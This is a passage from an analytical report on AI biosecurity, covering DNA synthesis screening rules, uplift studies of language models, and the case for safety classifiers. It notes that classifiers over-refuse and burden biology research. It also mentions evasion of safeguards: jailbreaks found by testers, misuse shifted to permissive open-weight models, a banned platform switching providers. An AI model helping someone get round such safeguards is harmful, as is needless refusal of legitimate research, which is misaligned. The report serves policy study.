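*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to the mid-2000s, when private groups developed software for companies to use voluntarily. The test that Amodei cited, in which 36 of 38 providers filled a dangerous order, came from Kevin Esvelt's laboratory. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt called getting the material "surprisingly easy".

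According to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024), the 36 providers included 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's own screening consortium. Membership of this voluntary scheme therefore guaranteed very little. The customer was an organisation that does no laboratory experiments, which should itself have raised suspicion, but only one company noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

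The orders were lightly disguised, and the result describes screening as it was in October 2023, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center notes. The software has since improved. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four recently updated screening programs on fragments of proteins of concern that AI had rewritten. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), better than US guidelines called for at the time. Upgrades improved the other two. But these tests of software didn't measure how many companies run a good program on every order or look into who the customer is, which was largely the subject of Esvelt's test.

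NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another proposed aid, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. This proof of concept puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins so that a DNA company could recognise where a sequence came from. The mark would presumably appear only if a model's developers or users choose to apply it, which is the same difficulty that classifiers have with open models.

US rules have tightened, though only for some customers. A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding in the life sciences, and an executive order of May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what it requires:

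- Anyone with federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
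- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and run mock attacks on suppliers, which until now have largely vouched for themselves.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover buyers without federal funding. A privately funded laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone for convenience, but they don't have to. Few of the lone attackers and small groups discussed earlier would hold a federal grant, so the policy helps against them only if suppliers voluntarily screen customers it doesn't cover.

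*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, includes further criticisms from American experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the machine rules apply only to new equipment and scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly.

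Congress could close the gap in coverage. A Senate bill introduced by Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in February 2026 would make screening mandatory for all companies that sell to US customers, with audits and mock attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill followed in August and went to committee. Major US synthesis companies support a rule for the whole market because those that screen carefully now compete with others that skip the expense. NTI hopes a combined law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

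*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses screening initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. It suggests that a US law could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to Americans. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a company that sells only in its home market would not have to comply.

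*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80 per cent of providers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting these targets would still leave some providers that fail, and an attacker needs only one, so the targets would give little protection if everyone knew which companies were careless. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to ensure that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers might let an order through.

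### Displacement or delay

One could conclude that classifiers on closed models merely displace misuse. On this view, someone whom Claude refuses can turn to a permissive open model, and the companies' customers have put up with false positives for nothing. SecureBio argues that the most robust safeguards offer "little practical security" if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are available. That condition may be nearly met, since no open-weight model in its BioTIER tests refused even half of the restricted questions. In one real case, the first of Anthropic's September cases, the operator of a research platform sent its biology requests to other companies' models after Anthropic banned the platform.

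An attacker who switches from a closed model to an open one still faces obstacles. Kimi K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its files would take up 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. An amateur would have to rent servers or use a hosting company, which could run its own classifier. An organised group would be able to run the model without much trouble, and organised groups seem to pose the most serious danger. Once such a group moves to its own machines, no company sees its requests, so driving it away with a classifier also removes the chance to notice it.

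The more favourable conclusion is that classifiers delay misuse, which leaves more time for other defences. Part of the reasoning comes from *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* by Adler (2025), who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI. He treats each powerful closed model as a leading indicator of what anyone will soon be able to download. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help ordinary people make biological weapons, and by Adler's argument this was also a warning about future open models. Adler concedes that Anthropic might have been wrong about the risk, or that laboratory materials might be a bigger obstacle than knowledge.

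Classifiers on closed models provide only a short delay, and it doesn't add up from one release to the next. If open models stay three months behind, each new ability becomes freely available three months later than it would have without classifiers, however many models the companies protect. The new US screening policy won't be in full force until October 2027, so even this partial measure will take longer to put into practice than the whole lag. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a national strategy that runs from detecting outbreaks and tracing their source to medical response and stronger industry. Work on that scale takes years, much longer than a delay of three to six months.

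Delay still seems the better description for now, because closed models are ahead and displaced users get weaker help. How long that lasts depends a good deal on the developers of open models. If they filter their training data, or hold back biology as Moonshot held back hacking, dangerous abilities could reach open models much later than general ones. If they don't, open models will eventually give a novice all the help that a known weapon requires, and a classifier on Claude will then do very little against that threat. The classifier would still matter for novel weapons, where a skilled team gains most from the newest model. Protection against known weapons would depend much more on the companies that sell DNA.

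## How uplift is measured and what the studies found

Researchers measure biological uplift indirectly, because a direct test would require people to try to make a biological weapon. The substitutes range from written questions to weeks of laboratory work with harmless materials. The table lists the main kinds of study.

| Kind of study | What researchers compare | What a positive result would show | What it would leave unproven |
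|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model's answers with experts' answers | The model has expert knowledge | Whether a novice could draw out that knowledge and use it |
| Planning exercise | Plans written with a model and plans written with only the internet | The model helps people write better plans | Whether anyone could carry out the plan |
| Computer-based task | Novices' results with and without a model | The model helps beginners solve hard technical problems | Whether they could do the physical work |
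| Laboratory trial | Novices' practical success with and without a model | The model helps beginners do physical work | Whether they could obtain materials and combine the steps into a whole project |
| Expert exercise | Specialists' work with and without a model, or their judgement of its help | The model adds something to people who are already skilled | Whether a real team could make a novel weapon |

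For novices, the measured uplift has mostly been large in tests on a computer and small or undetectable in the laboratory.

### Knowledge tests

SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test around problems that virologists meet in practice. Experts average about 0.22 out of 1. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Scores have kept rising, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.574 in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's risk evaluations.

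A low score on such a test is more informative than a high one. When models scored below experts, companies could cite the tests as a reason to rule out serious risk. METR observes that models now beat experts on most of them, so companies can no longer use the tests that way. But a high score doesn't establish danger, because experts wrote the questions in technical language that a novice might not think to use.

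### Planning exercises

RAND, an American research institute, published the best-known early planning study in 2024. It randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). There were 15 teams of several types, and the plans written with a model were not significantly more or less workable than those written without one (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND found in about 64 per cent of such experiments.

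With so few teams, RAND's study could have detected only a very large effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023 and still had their ordinary safeguards, so refusals held some teams back. The result is therefore better evidence about the products on sale at the time than about what the underlying models could do.

OpenAI ran a larger experiment with GPT-4 at about the same time, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither change was statistically significant. The larger gain for experts was an early hint that people need some knowledge to use a model well.

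In 2025 Anthropic reported much clearer uplift. It gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People who used the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The results contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards.

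Two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference from RAND's result, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards and used a different task and scoring system. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better models from that of fewer refusals. Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of participants in the 2025 trials, so it is hard to judge how precise the results are.

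A much larger study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights found no such effect for biology. Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 people with some relevant education but no expertise, 139 of whom worked on biological scenarios. Some participants had only the internet and others had a model from the start. A third group wrote a plan with the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The specialists who graded the plans did not know which ones involved a model.

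Gupta and colleagues set a demanding test for "material uplift". An improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological scenarios passed. Biology showed the least uplift of the four weapon types, and the lowest of the specialists' average estimates was a 2.6 per cent chance that a model-assisted biology plan would cause mass casualties.

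Such a strict rule protects against false alarms, but it would also miss a real benefit that appeared only when people wrote a plan from scratch. The study covered one unnamed model before its release, so its result for biology doesn't contradict Anthropic's result for Opus 4. Specialists still rated the model's instruction as good as an expert's in 19 per cent of the biology cases, so expert-level instruction evidently doesn't guarantee a better plan.

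A company can also compare its model with another model instead of with the internet. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a planning trial in which ten people used Beam, the company's first open-weight model, and ten used another open-weight model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This comparison suits a company deciding whether releasing a new open-weight model would add to the danger from existing ones. It doesn't measure how much either model helps people beyond what they could do with the internet alone, and with only ten people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a substantial difference between the models.

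### Computer-based tasks

The strongest published evidence that AI models help novices comes from tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and spent two months alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most did a single task under one condition. The tasks came from eight sets of difficult problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

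Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It is larger because the odds of a correct answer, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, grow faster than accuracy. The effect is large by either measure, although novices with models were still right only about one time in six.

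The novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On the virology test, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use a model.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with models scored 0.253. The novices evidently did not ask for, or did not trust, much of what the models could have told them. A study of novices can therefore underestimate how much a model would help someone who knew how to use it. People improved on the models most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam, a general test, but this is weak evidence because a few participants had found its questions posted in full online.

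In one set of tasks the models made no clear difference, with novices scoring 0.534 with models and 0.582 without them. Every participant had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the work, finding the right source. If so, part of the uplift in other tasks came from better searching. Model refusals and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions also affected these scores, so the explanation is tentative.

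Safeguards hardly impeded the novices. Of the participants with access to models, 89.6 per cent gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. However, only 11 per cent used Claude Opus 4, the only Claude model offered that had ASL-3 classifiers at the time.

### Laboratory trials with novices

In a small 2024 pilot, Anthropic asked eight people to carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic took this to suggest that practical skill might be less of an obstacle than many assumed, at least for simple work.

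*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly larger pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five given OpenAI's o1 and internet access completed a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five given only internet access. If the model had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance in about one in four such trials.

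The paper reports that after a second attempt, there were four successes with the model and three without it. Its description of the second attempts implies only two successes without the model, so the count is uncertain. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of this kind should focus on how models help people rather than on reaching statistical significance. Close observation can show where a safeguard would do the most good. For example, an earlier multimodal version of ChatGPT repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model also needs to know how much the model helps, and ten participants are too few for a usable estimate.

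Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet with the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers. The funders included the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio.

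Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions or human help. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't choose a more striking one later. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have put the model group ahead, and the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759). The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate of the group without models, so the result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

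Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would finish. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 forecasters with outstanding records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result. Their forecasts of 12 and 27 per cent were lower, but still far too high. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

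The model group did better on most of the trial's other measures, including success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference in success rate was on one of the more basic tasks, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was statistically significant (p = 0.025). That result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because it was one of several comparisons.

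People with models also got further through the tasks and had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that models would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the range includes no benefit. A modest benefit is still most likely. Partial progress matters more for a real attacker than it did in the trial, because an attacker wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

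Participants didn't find the models especially helpful. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a physical technique that is hard to describe. Two-fifths of the group with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. But heavier use of the models didn't predict more success, so it isn't clear that encouraging it would have changed the outcome.

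The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to complete a whole project. But participants could work only four hours a day and could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for help. METR, whose lessons come from a member of the trial team, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

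### Practical skill or bad advice

The usual explanation for the weak laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain through experience and can't easily write down. If this is the main obstacle, better models may not help novices much. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

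The Active Site trial gives each side some support. Hong and colleagues had expected one of the three core tasks to be difficult because scientists normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Very few people in either group completed the other two.

A later analysis suggests that some of those failures had little to do with practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reconstructed what people in the model group had done from their conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that depended on a choice of materials, which participants could make at a computer before any practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the right materials but only 12 had completed the task, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the cause.

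Many of those 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the model group used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method, so only 29 were in a position to succeed at the practical part. Twelve of them did, which is 41 per cent of the 29, compared with 21 per cent of the 56.

The models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

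That prediction is reasonable, but the 41 per cent probably overstates what the others would have achieved with better advice, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful or more capable in the laboratory. Even so, the analysis makes the original result less reassuring, since the next release may correct a mistake in a model's advice, while a shortage of practical skill might protect against many generations of models.

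### Exercises with experts

Novice trials can't show whether a model would help a skilled team create something new, which is the concern behind Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran two uplift trials and also asked experts to probe the model directly. According to *Section 2*, average scores in the virology planning trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview with additional tools. Plans made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans made with the older Opus 4.6.

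These are large improvements, but a plan with four critical failures would still not work. The participants were better qualified than those in the novice studies, but the trial also tested written plans, so it was no more realistic than other planning studies. No published trial seems to have measured uplift for trained scientists in a laboratory.

As its models improved, Anthropic became less confident that they fell short of the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 fell short but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5, though below the threshold, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about the threshold in September, again with some uncertainty.

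MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the September decision, objected that most of it depended on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. The experts mainly found that the model lacked strategic judgement, good original ideas and well-calibrated confidence in its technical advice. These qualities are hard to score, so the conclusion depends heavily on who the experts are and how well they use the model.

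A small panel can also miss help that a model gives only occasionally. If a model would give decisive help to one expert in ten, a panel of eight would have a 43 per cent chance of including nobody it helped. Well-resourced attackers could keep trying for months with different people and approaches, so a few experts' failure to get useful help is limited evidence that such attackers would fail.

Better trials with experts would be difficult to run. METR points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Work closer to a real threat also needs stricter oversight. As a result, there is the least evidence about the users who could probably do the most with a model's help.

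### The sceptical review of 2024

In December 2024, before most of these studies, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They considered two possible dangers: language models that help people find information and make plans, and specialised AI tools that help design biological material. They found the research immature and often speculative, with weak methods and too little transparency. In their view, the available evidence suggested that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

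Later work has largely answered their criticism of the methods, at least for novices. Active Site's trial had random assignment, an internet control group, blind assessment and a measure of success registered in advance. Zhang and colleagues tested people on long tasks with several models. Researchers have now directly tested whether good answers from a model lead to good laboratory work.

The results of these better studies don't all support the sceptics. The novices' failure in the laboratory fits the view that models from mid-2025 posed little immediate danger in inexperienced hands. But the large gains on computer-based tasks and in Anthropic's planning trials are evidence against extending that reassurance to information and planning. The review's conclusion was reasonable for the models and evidence of 2024, but anyone who cites it about Mythos now is applying it to a very different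 model.

Their complaint about transparency remains valid. Gupta and colleagues cite an assessment of AI companies' model reports which found that none met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The human trials described here tested general language models, so they do not settle whether specialised design tools provide uplift. In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues still describe the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

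### Trials that finish too late

Active Site's trial, the largest laboratory trial, provides evidence about models that are now more than a year old. METR counts four new frontier models that launched while the trial was running. Participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026, four months before Anthropic released Fable 5.

Model releases have not slowed. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by 11 November Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was reviewing the successor's system card, which includes a section on biological threats. An eight-week trial that began on the day Mythos 5.1 came out would barely have finished collecting data by then.

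An uplift result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Chan and colleagues note that a model can become more capable when software lets it plan, use other programs and act on the results. According to METR, outside developers may need months after a release to build such tools. A trial conducted at launch would miss the effect of these tools, as would any trial that gives people only a chat window.

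METR considers the main constraint on uplift trials to be a shortage of people who can organise them, rather than cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. The trial also took four people more than a year of full-time work, but METR expects later ones to be quicker because much of the preparation is already done.

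METR therefore proposes running a large trial about every six months, with several models in each. Companies would continue to use quicker tests for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. This seems more practical than delaying each release for its own trial. Repeated trials would also show whether uplift is growing, which a single trial can't do.

The proposal depends on being able to correct a mistake. If a trial found that a closed model was more dangerous than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards, and METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Developers can't do this with open-weight models after release, and these models lag closed ones by so little that one of similar general ability could be available before a twice-yearly trial had tested the closed model.

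## The case for adding classifiers before the danger is proven

Good trials take longer than the gap between model releases, so companies have to choose safeguards before they know the results. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone make a biological weapon, and it added classifiers anyway. OpenAI took a similar step two months later.

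### Two decisions without proof

Anthropic's policy called for ASL-3 safeguards on any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. It also required them for models that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that level, so Anthropic did not need evidence of danger to turn the classifiers on.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for these protections to go without them. But it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, so after the model's launch Anthropic decided to use the protections on its next leading model even if the need was still unproven. Anthropic wanted the protections ready before it might have to use them, and it expected to need several rounds of refinement.

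Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still hadn't determined whether the model crossed the threshold when it released Opus 4 with the classifiers in May 2025. It said it might remove them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

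The restrictions were narrow. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic designed them to stop extended help with a weapons project rather than block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, because its results did not approach the threshold.

In June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) rejected the idea that a company could "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards. On 17 July, the company released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence"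 that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's test results were mixed. The new model did no better than earlier ones at virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert at correcting flawed laboratory protocols. SecureBio found it better than OpenAI's o3 at tasks that required finding and combining many sources. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version trained not to refuse. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

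OpenAI justified its decision mainly by arguing that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that small gains add up. This argument doesn't show which model crosses the threshold, and OpenAI could have made much the same argument one release earlier or later. NTI's *Risky Business* nevertheless praised the classification as an example for other developers.

### The argument and its critics

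The case for acting this early combines four claims:

- A biological attack could do vast harm that nobody can reverse.
- Proof that a model makes an attack more likely would come too late.
- Classifiers take months to tune, so a company can't add good ones on the day it discovers that it needs them.
- Classifiers are cheap, and a company can loosen them later.

Few people dispute how severe the harm could be. An infectious agent can spread far beyond its first victims, and Amodei points out that it spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise a huge response very quickly. But severity matters here only if AI makes an attack more likely. The anonymous biologist who wrote for Cremieux argued that all technology is dual-use, that a vivid catastrophe in an essay justifies nothing, and that anyone who wants restrictions has to show that a technology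 is unusually dangerous. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* similarly called for both a sound account of how AI would raise the risk and a robust way to test it, a standard that neither company met in 2025.

Anthropic had some evidence for adding the classifiers before the danger was proven. Its tests gave it a reason to put them on Opus 4 but not on Sonnet 4, even though the tests couldn't establish how dangerous either model was. That question is still open, because later evidence shows large gains for novices working on a computer but no clear gains in the laboratory. Anthropic considers biological misuse a low-probability, high-impact risk, and its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

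The claim that proof would come late has held up well. Active Site's laboratory results came out nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. Anthropic's (2026) policy review, from the same month, described a "zone of ambiguity" where its quick tests could not show whether the risk was low or high.

The biologist also argues that models and biology both advance gradually, if quickly, which leaves time for a measured response, and that acting in advance would make sense only if dangerous abilities arrived in a sudden leap. OpenAI looked at the same gradual progress and concluded that it should act in advance.

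In most industries, regulators can wait for evidence of harm before adding controls, because a product that becomes slightly more dangerous causes slightly more accidents, which they can count. Rare catastrophes don't provide that warning. The risk of one could grow fivefold, and ten years would still probably pass without a disaster. If the annual chance of a disaster is 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is 97 per cent. If the annual chance rises to 1.5 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is still 86 per cent.

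With hindsight, Opus 4 may not have needed its classifiers, since Active Site found so little practical benefit from models of that period. That doesn't make adding them a mistake, because Anthropic couldn't have known the result in May 2025. But if trials repeatedly found little benefit from models that companies had flagged, that would be a good reason to think the companies' threshold for adding safeguards was too low.

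Starting early helped both companies tune their safeguards. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic paid testers to attack the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company then found remedies for them. OpenAI ran early versions of its safeguards on models below its threshold, including o3, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review.

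However, the need for tuning is a reason to build classifiers early, not necessarily to block anyone with them. A company could run a classifier silently and record what it would have blocked, which would reveal most of the false positives without refusing any requests. Meanwhile, paid testers could attack a version that does block. The case for blocking real users before the danger is clear also depends on the other claims being true.

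An unfinished classifier might also give false comfort. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's head of safety systems called for "near perfection", with human monitors to catch whatever the automated systems miss. An imperfect classifier can still hinder a novice who needs reliable help with many steps, but it can do harm if people trust it too much, as Anthropic did when it rated its risk "very low" while the classifiers were off for its contractors.

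Trust in a classifier can also affect what a company releases. Suppose a classifier stops 90 per cent of the help an attacker would get from a model, and the company therefore feels able to release a model 20 times as useful to attackers. Attackers would then get twice as much help as the first model would have given them without a classifier. The classifier reduces the danger only if the company would have released the same model without it.

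This objection is weaker against the decisions of 2025 than against later ones. Adler observes that a company that delays a release for more careful testing may fall behind a less cautious competitor. If Anthropic and OpenAI had insisted on proof of danger before adding classifiers, they would probably have released Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent with weaker safeguards rather than withheld them. If a model is clearly dangerous, the alternative to releasing it with a classifier may be not to release it at all, so misplaced trust in the classifier could do much more damage.

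Classifiers are cheap for the companies that use them. Anthropic reports that it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs", and the computing they need has since fallen sharply. Classifiers also harm biology research, as the complaints about Fable 5 showed, but that harm is much harder to measure. A company can count refusals, but the total doesn't show whether a scientist lost five minutes or dropped a promising idea, and it leaves out people who have stopped asking. The narrow rules of May 2025 probably did little harm of this kind, but that is little evidence of what broader rules would do.

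### When a control is worth its cost

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A control is worth having when

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the control reduces the probability of a disaster, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens, and *C* is the full cost of the control over the same period. The rule doesn't require proof that a model is dangerous. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a model adds one percentage point to the annual risk, and a classifier would remove half of any added risk, then Δ*p* is 0.05 percentage points.

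The best-known numbers for such a calculation come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5 per cent chance if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Even at the minimum of 100,000 deaths, that increase of 1.2 percentage points adds 1,200 expected deaths a year.

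The survey estimated the effect of safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI has enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus. The median expert put the annual risk there at 1.25 per cent, falling to 0.4 per cent with safeguards. Those safeguards combine closed weights and jailbreak protection for frontier models with a requirement in major economies that DNA companies screen customers and orders. The experts did not estimate the effect of classifiers alone, and an important part of the package is missing because capable open-weight models are only months behind.

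The table therefore assumes, for illustration, that classifiers provide a tenth of the benefit. It values each life saved at $8.75 million, a figure from the US disaster agency FEMA.

| Assumptions | Fall in annual risk, in percentage points | Deaths in one epidemic | Expected deaths avoided per year | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole package | 0.85 | 100,000 | 850 | $7.4 billion |
| Classifiers alone, at a tenth of the effect | 0.085 | 100,000 | 85 | $740 million |
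| Classifiers alone, deadlier epidemic | 0.085 | 2.5 million | 2,125 | $19 billion |
| Classifiers alone, low estimate of the risk | 0.0014 | 100,000 | 1.4 | $12 million |
| Classifiers alone, high estimate of the risk and deadlier epidemic | 0.28 | 2.5 million | 7,100 | $62 billion |

The low and high estimates reflect how much forecasters disagree. When Parry and colleagues asked a later group about a similar disaster, the median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the answers were 0.005 per cent or lower and a quarter were 1 per cent or higher. The last two rows scale the benefit of classifiers down and up in proportion, and the value of the same control differs between them by a factor of 5,000.

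Suppose AI companies together spend $50 billion a year running their models. Classifiers that add 1 per cent to that would cost $500 million, so the control in the second row would be just worth its cost. Classifiers that add 5 per cent would cost $2.5 billion, which is more than the control would be worth. Assuming a deadlier epidemic, the control would easily be worth either amount, but using the low estimate of the risk, it would be worth neither.

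Those costs cover only computing. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so if classifiers slowed medical progress enough to raise that number by one part in 700,000, the extra deaths would cancel out the 85 lives saved in the second row. For the deadlier epidemic, the limit is about one part in 28,000. Nobody has measured classifiers' effect on medical progress. A narrow rule that rarely affects real research could plausibly stay below either limit, but that is much less certain for a rule that blocks most of biology.

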